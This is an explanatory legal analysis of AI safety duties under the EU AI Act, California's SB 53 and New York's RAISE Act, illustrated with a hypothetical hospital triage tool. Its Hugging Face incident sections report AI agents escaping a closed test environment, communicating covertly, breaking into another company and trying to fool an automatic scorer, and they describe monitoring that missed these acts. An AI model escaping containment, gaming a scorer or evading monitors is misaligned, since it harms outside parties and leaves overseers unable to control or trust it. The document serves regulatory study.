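# Legal duties for the safety of deployed AI systems, and how regulators make operators show that high-impact systems are safe

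## What counts as a legal duty of safety, and what does assurance add?

Hospitals use AI systems to rank patients, banks use them to screen borrowers, and software companies let them write and run code. The law increasingly holds someone responsible when such a system is unsafe. Under long-standing law in most countries, a person who carelessly injures another owes compensation, whatever tool was involved. More recently, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, California enacted a statute on the most powerful AI models in September 2025, and a South Korean framework law took effect in January 2026. These newer laws require companies to test, document, monitor and report, so that officials have evidence beyond a company's own claims. Assurance is the production and checking of such evidence. Regulators have relied on it for decades for reactors, oil platforms,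 aircraft and medical devices, and much of the current debate is about whether it can work for AI.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. American statutes usually use the term "developer" instead of "provider".

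Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool for its emergency department that uses nurses' notes and patients' vital signs to propose the order in which doctors should see people. The company that built the tool is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. If the tool ranks a man with a failing heart behind a child with a sprained wrist, the man may die in the waiting room. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on what duties the provider and the deployer each owed.

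### The parts of a duty

A legal duty has five parts: who owes it, to whom, what triggers it, what standard it sets, and what follows a breach. California's SB 53 (text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) includes all five in its rule on incident reports. A "frontier developer" owes the duty, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the report. The trigger is the discovery of a "critical safety incident", and the standard is a deadline of 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours and the report goes to a suitable public authority, such as the police. A breach can bring civil penalties.

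The remedy for breaching a safety duty depends largely on whom the company owes it to. A hospital owes its patient reasonable care, so an injured patient can sue for damages. A company that fails to file a required report with a state office will usually face a fine, but the people its system hurt receive none of that money.

A legal duty can require either a result or reasonable care. Someone who owes a result is in breach if it fails to appear, however hard they tried, while someone who owes care is in breach only if they did less than a careful person would have done. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act moved one duty from result towards care. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, companies previously had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to "take measures to support" that understanding.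 (The old text already included the words "to their best extent", so the change was one of degree.) Safety duties for AI tend towards care because a software company can't promise that its system will never make a mistake, just as a triage nurse can't promise never to misjudge a patient. But to judge care, a regulator has to know what the company did and what it knew at the time, whereas it can check a result from outside.

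Rules also differ in how much they leave to the company. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure. For example, SB 53 requires a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. A goal-setting rule specifies the outcome and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. One example is the AI Act's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals to the amending law list possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering the output, but do not require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them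 sufficiently unlikely, so the provider needs evidence of their effect.

SB 53 fits neither description well. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but developers largely decide what the framework contains. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written while the bill was still under debate, noted that it set no particular standards for these plans and only required developers to explain themselves. The words "due care" appear in the legislature's opening findings, which are not binding. On its face, the statute allows a company to comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

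Legal duties also differ in when they apply. Some apply before release. The main European one is conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Others apply for as long as the system is in use. These include reporting serious incidents and post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing review of how the system performs. The triage tool needs both kinds. A provider can test it on last year's patients before the sale, but only monitoring will show whether it does badly in a flu epidemic or in a hospital with many more elderly patients.

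### How the law picks out the systems that matter

Legislators do not want to impose all these requirements on a spam filter, so they have found two ways to single out high-impact systems, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm life, health, safety or basic rights.

The first is to classify a system by its use. The EU's list of high-risk uses, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers eight areas, including policing, education, hiring and credit scoring, and it names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's guidance, *Essential Services*, confirms that the list includes a tool which ranks emergency patients without any clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that also diagnoses may be high-risk for another reason. According to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, an AI system is also high-risk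 if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. Medical devices are among the products covered. None of this binds the provider of our triage tool yet, as the legislature has postponed the duties for listed uses until 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. South Korea also uses a list, of "high-impact" fields such as energy, drinking water, health care and loan screening. Canada's bill on high-impact systems would have done the same, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

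The second way is to go by what a model can do, or by the computing power used to train it. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. It attaches extra duties to those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

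Each method misses some systems that the other covers. A triage tool built on a small model can kill someone even though the model falls far below 10^26 operations, and a general-purpose model has no single use to look up on a list. Classification by use also depends on how the provider describes the system. Since the 2026 amendments, an AI component counts as having a safety function only if protecting people or property from risk is its intended purpose "as determined by the provider". A compute threshold is harder to avoid through careful description, but it goes out of date. The California legislature has told a state agency to recommend every year whether the definitions need updating, and conceded in its findings that smaller models may one day pose the same dangers.

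### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. Agents are programs, built on a language model, that act on a computer with little human direction. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had never meant to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, played a smaller part. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to measure the models' capabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, each in a closed environment without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

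Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account puts more weight on looking up solutions. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

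The chronology matters most for the law. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's technical report. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed, though those leading the response did not know what the May sightings had meant. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Hugging Face detected it independently and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day.

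### Why a duty needs evidence

Even if a statute in force that June had required OpenAI to take reasonable care in testing its models, no official could have enforced it, because none knew about the messages, the alarm or the decision to carry on. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, describes a major gap between what companies and governments know about the technology. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED said in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often such things happen at companies that keep quiet. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company had publicly disclosed 27 cases of losing control of agents in testing but admitted more than 80 to investigators.

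Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI invited METR, set the dates it could examine, and had the right to redact non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that not wanting to deter companies from future investigations had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, which shows how little leverage an investigator has when it needs a company's consent.

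The hospital has the same problem, though it is less visible. Its staff see which patients deteriorate in the waiting room but don't know what data the provider trained the tool on, and the provider may never hear about those patients. A health inspector gets neither kind of information unless someone is obliged to hand it over.

When a victim sues after an injury, a court can force a company to disclose such facts. This may be good enough for harms that are frequent and modest, since the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works poorly for harms that are rare and very large.

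An assurance regime deals with the problem by making the company produce the evidence in advance. Its rules set out who must produce the evidence, who judges it, and what happens if it falls short. The provider of the triage tool would have to show how often the software ranked urgent patients too low in hospitals like the one buying it, and how a nurse can overrule it. In the most demanding regimes, the evidence takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Inadequate or missing evidence becomes a breach in itself, so the regulator can act before patients are harmed.

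It is hard to say how much this would have helped in July. An assessor who asked OpenAI to show that its monitoring covered the tests would have found that the company's system for watching the models' written reasoning was not running on those tests. OpenAI believes the current version of that system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had tested and validated the closed environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. An honest file of evidence would have included that test and wrongly indicated that the environment was secure.

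Badly drafted rules can also discourage companies from looking for evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has an incentive to assess less.

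### Was that system deployed?

Many of these duties start when the provider sells the system, releases it or puts it to work. Those duties apply to the triage tool from the day the hospital switches it on. It is much less clear that they ever applied to OpenAI's research model, although the model was running on real computers and damaged another company.

Under SB 53, a model used only inside the company is not deployed. To "deploy" means to make a model available to a third party, and even that does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The published framework must still cover risks from internal use, however, and the duty to report incidents applies to unreleased models too. This incident probably fell outside that duty because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as death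 or bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in meets every element of it. The statute excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and nobody designed OpenAI's test to elicit an attack on an outside company, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the statute expressly excludes this kind of test. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a briefing from a Washington policy institute, found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents at all.

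European law is more open to argument. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Küsters, of the think tank cep, therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the episode probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which covers a separate episode, also notes that the incident duties for the most capable models begin once a model is on the market. But "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers systems that a company uses only in-house. He argues that it generally does, unless the system exists solely for scientific research, but that testing before such internal use is arguably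 excluded. On his reading, a model that OpenAI uses every day to write code would be in service, but a hacking test of that model before such use would fall outside the Act.

DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European association of small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in Europe and that its provider already has duties under the Act, including reporting serious incidents. This is the best argument that European law did apply, but it is weakened by the fact that Sol's agents were not the main force behind the break-in and were running in a test set-up that no customer could buy.

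The question will probably extend beyond one summer's accident. Arnold and Llerena expect AI companies to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They think the gap between the models these companies use internally and the ones they sell may grow.

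## What does European Union law require once an AI system is in use?

The AI Act contains two main sets of safety duties, and only one has taken effect. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses on the Act's list, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, such as hiring or triage software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendments, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*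 (2026) marks them in the full Act.

### What the provider owes before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process, which the Act calls a "system". The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the AI system's intended use, estimate these and the risks of foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must repeat this process throughout the AI system's life, using what it learns from customers. It should first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then control the ones it cannot remove, and give users the information and training they need. The provider must also test the AI system against measures and thresholds set in advance, so the maker of the triage tool could not run its tests first and then decide that missing one heart attack in fifty was good enough. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no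 figure and leaves the first judgement to the provider.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, later changes and incident reporting, and named responsibilities for managers and staff. The 2026 amendments allow all small and medium-sized firms, not just the very smallest, to use a simplified version, but these firms must still provide the same level of protection.

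The provider then has to show that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 43, most providers of listed systems will do this themselves. In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider checks its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the label a product needs for sale in the EU. No outsider has to review the file before the sale. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes facial recognition, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, a private or public assessor approved by a national authority.

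AI systems in regulated products go through the procedure that the product law prescribes, which for many medical devices means assessment by a notified body. If a system is both a regulated product and on the list of high-risk uses, the amendments require the provider to follow the product procedure. A triage tool that only ranks patients can therefore go on sale after its maker's own assessment, while one that also suggests diagnoses may need an outside assessment as a medical device. A bad ranking could kill as many people as a bad diagnosis, so the difference is due more to the history of product law than to the size of the risk.

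European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity" with the Act on the points it covers. An authority can still show that the system is unsafe, but the provider does not have to prove from scratch that its methods were adequate. Without standards, each company must work out for itself what the Act means by, for instance, an appropriate level of accuracy. Some product laws also let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards avoid using a notified body, which is an outside assessor. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute, covering all the AI requirements. Delays in the standards therefore push more manufacturers towards outside assessment.

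A system needs a new assessment if the provider substantially modifies it after the sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment are exempt, so the system can keep learning within limits set in advance.

### What provider and hospital owe during use

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring under a written plan for as long as the system is in use. The data can come from customers or other sources. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a binding template for the plan, but it will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation but will probably make the results harder to compare.

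Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not meet the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must tell its distributors and customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

Deployers have duties of their own under Article 26. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who can see that a ranking is wrong but has no power to change it does not meet the oversight requirement. The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor how the tool performs, and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to believe that the tool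 is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority.

Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a listed system. Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The hospital would describe how it will use the tool, who will be affected, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and how patients can complain. It would send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, but would not have to wait for approval. Since the amendments, it can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same information.

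### The deadlines for reporting an incident

A "serious incident" is a failure of an AI system that leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, the definition can include failures of software that only gives advice, such as the triage tool.

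Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

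Suppose the provider first puts the triage tool on the market in January 2028, and a public hospital buys it. By then, the provider has done its risk management and testing, assessed its own compliance, and registered the tool in an EU database. The hospital has sent in its fundamental rights assessment and trained the nurses who will oversee the tool.

On 7 March the tool ranks a man with a failing heart near the bottom of the queue, and he dies. On 10 March the hospital's review finds the ranking. The hospital must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and no later than 20 March. A stricter reading would count from the death and give 17 March. The later date fits the definition better, since a death is a "serious incident" only if the system had a part in it, but a careful provider would report by the earlier one.

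The provider also depends on the hospital to share its findings quickly, because the period runs from the day on which the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the hospital withheld its findings until 18 March, the provider might have only two days left.

The first report can be incomplete. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, so an engineer who patches the tool overnight could put the company in breach. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which means until 27 March if the report arrives on the last day allowed. If the software turns out not to meet the requirements, the provider must correct or withdraw it and warn the other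 hospitals using it.

Three variations would change who hears about the death:

- If the tool is a medical device, the death goes to the authorities under the EU's medical device rules, which also allow 10 days. The AI Act then requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights.
- If the provider built the tool on its own general-purpose model, and the tool is not a regulated product, the amendments send the report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.
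- If the provider built the tool on another company's model, that company may never find out. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, points out that the Act does not require providers of ordinary general-purpose models and the companies that build on them to share information about serious incidents. The Act does require a written agreement between the two on information and technical access, so a careful buyer could put incident reports in the contract.

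### Do the monitoring and reporting duties already apply?

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change its starting date.

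In practice these two articles do not yet bind anyone, because they concern "high-risk AI systems" and Article 6, which gives systems that status, has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, including every such system on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The September 2027 deadline for the guidance on monitoring plans suggests that the legislature expects the first plans that December. The European Commission did state on its website that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026, but it wrote this when the classification rules were due to start on the same day.

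If the man had died in December 2026, neither the provider nor the hospital would have had to report his death under Article 73. Medical device law might have required a report, and his family could still sue. But regulators could not use the AI Act's incident reports to learn how often triage software fails in European hospitals.

### The case for the delay and the case against it

In the amending regulation's recitals, the legislature explains that it delayed the requirements because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for approving assessors were all late. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance required, at a cost that the legislature thought the original date did not justify. This argument is strong where the law requires an outside assessment, because a company cannot get a certificate if no assessor has been approved to issue one.

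The case for delay is weaker for other duties, because a hospital can train its nurses, keep its logs and report a death without a European standard. The legislature could have let those duties start on time, although it would first have had to separate them from the classification rules.

The delay also has a lasting effect because older systems are exempt. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A triage tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, while a competitor launched in January 2028 would have to comply in full. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer. Systems meant for public authorities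 must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that would probably cover many public hospitals but not private ones.

The amendments appear to reduce the level of protection for systems that reach the market before the new dates, despite the recitals' claim to the contrary. The new dates are fixed, so the same problem will return if the standards are late again.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models are already in force, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, the provider of nearly any such model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 53 does not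 require the provider to watch what happens after release, and CERRE notes that providers of ordinary models have no duties comparable to post-market monitoring.

Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft and tampering; and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

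Those phrases are vague, so the Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the detail. The Commission published the current code in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each company writes a framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept. The company must consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. It then evaluates the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well, and reports the results to the AI Office. It commits to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. This resembles a safety case more closely than anything in the rules for high-risk systems, but as with California's frameworks, the company largely sets its own standard.

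The Code also puts numbers on "without undue delay". Its time limits run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | High-risk system (Article 73) | Systemic-risk model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
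| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. But the recitals to the 2026 amendments state that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard creates that presumption. A company that follows the Code can therefore still be in breach of the Act, and failing to follow it is not automatically a breach. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding across the EU, so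 the Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

### Does the research exclusion cover the Hugging Face incident?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test that mainly involved an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exclusion means the Act does not cover such testing.

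*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that three definitions in the EU's AI Act together exclude unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research before release, and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" both depend on making a model available in the EU. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels quoted in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), calls the Act "product legislation" for this reason. The broader term "putting into service" does little to bring unreleased models under the Act, because the Act defines it for AI systems and not for models.

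The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that the duties for each of the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this some support, since it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The recital on general-purpose models supports both sides. One sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The next, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models used solely for research before release from the definition, but adds that they must comply once they reach the market. The Commission's reading is convincing for a model that a company later sells, because the early tests are then part of a product's history, but much less so for a research model that never becomes a product.

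The exclusion in Article 2(8) may also not apply because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents escaped from a closed environment and damaged a real company. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system meets the legal requirements. An escape would be hard to describe as a trial. Yet if escapes do not count, the result is odd, because a company has legal duties when it plans a test on the open internet but none when it causes the same damage through poor containment.

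The better argument that the Hugging Face incident was reportable is that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so tests of it did not come "prior to" its release. This argument would not work if only unreleased models had been involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

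Even if the Act applies, the incident must also have been "serious". Nobody died and no power station failed, but the intruders' access to customer data might count as serious harm to property or as a breach of data protection rights. The Code is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If the Code's five-day reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, the report was due by 25 July.

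OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. This does not settle the argument, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The term "serious incident" also leaves companies room to decide what to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about agents that targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Independent researchers had revealed the episode. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

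TNW reported that OpenAI had filed a report on another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board, but Euractiv wrote that it had not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the Code has no deadline for an event of that kind. This gap is significant because agents that quietly find a way to communicate may do no measurable harm at the time, yet OpenAI's staff had seen such behaviour in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

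The Commission may soon have to defend its interpretation of the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' intrusions. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027.

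## What does law in the United States require of AI developers?

Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of AI models, so the American duties closest to the EU's rules for systemic-risk models come from the states. California's duties have applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on the largest models, in May 2026. The White House relies on voluntary agreements and requests to individual companies. Members of Congress have proposed competing bills, some of which would go much further than California's or New York's laws.

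Nearly all of these requirements concern frontier models. The company that makes the hospital's triage tool would have no duties under the California or New York statutes unless it had trained a frontier model itself, though federal medical device rules might cover the tool.

### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started a training run intended to produce one. All of these developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above the statute's threshold are "large" developers and must also follow the safety framework they publish.

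Most of the statute depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of one of three kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
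- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of event the definition covers, a cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also requires a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a chatbot contributing to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate conversations.

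A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The most important are the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Others include its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

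The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most of the report is product information, such as intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A hospital or software company choosing between models could compare these summaries, although the assessments may differ because each developer decides how to run its own.

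A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps internal. The framework covers internal use only in general terms, and the summaries of internal risk assessments go to the state, so the public would not learn from either that a particular unreleased model exists. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in could therefore have remained unknown to outsiders even if OpenAI had complied fully.

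Developers and members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but starting in 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names. The summaries will give some idea of how often serious incidents occur, but they won't help customers decide which developer to trust.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a covered employee who reports a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute, or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is valuable because a company can endanger the public without breaking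 any law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

But the statute covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call staff at OpenAI who looked at the monitoring alarm in June would probably have qualified. An engineer on another team who noticed the agents' messages might not have, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

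### What New York adds

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the amended Act as close to California's statute in many respects. It uses the same computing threshold and also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A San Francisco company must therefore comply if its model has users in New York.

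The two laws differ most on incident reporting and on the regulator. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The department also has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore make its requirements more detailed than California's without passing another law. New York's RAISE Act, however, has no whistleblower protection of its own.

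The amendments also removed the Act's only real limit on what companies may release. The version passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable. But courts apply similarly vague standards to cars and medicines, and the prohibition would have let New York act against a dangerous release even if the company had followed its own plan.

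### The limits of making companies follow their own plans

Both states largely require a company to say what it will do about catastrophic risk and then do it. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, describes the duties in California's law as "disclosure and transparency obligations". Still, a company now breaches a statute if it quietly abandons its published safety policy, or if it makes a materially misleading claim about how well it is following that policy, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

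The weakness is that a company's legal risk depends on how much it promises. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that gives a novice significant help in making a pathogen, and another promises only to "take such findings into account". Both find that their new models give this kind of help, and release them. The first is in breach, but the second probably isn't, even though the danger to the public is the same. The first company therefore has a legal reason to write a vaguer plan next time.

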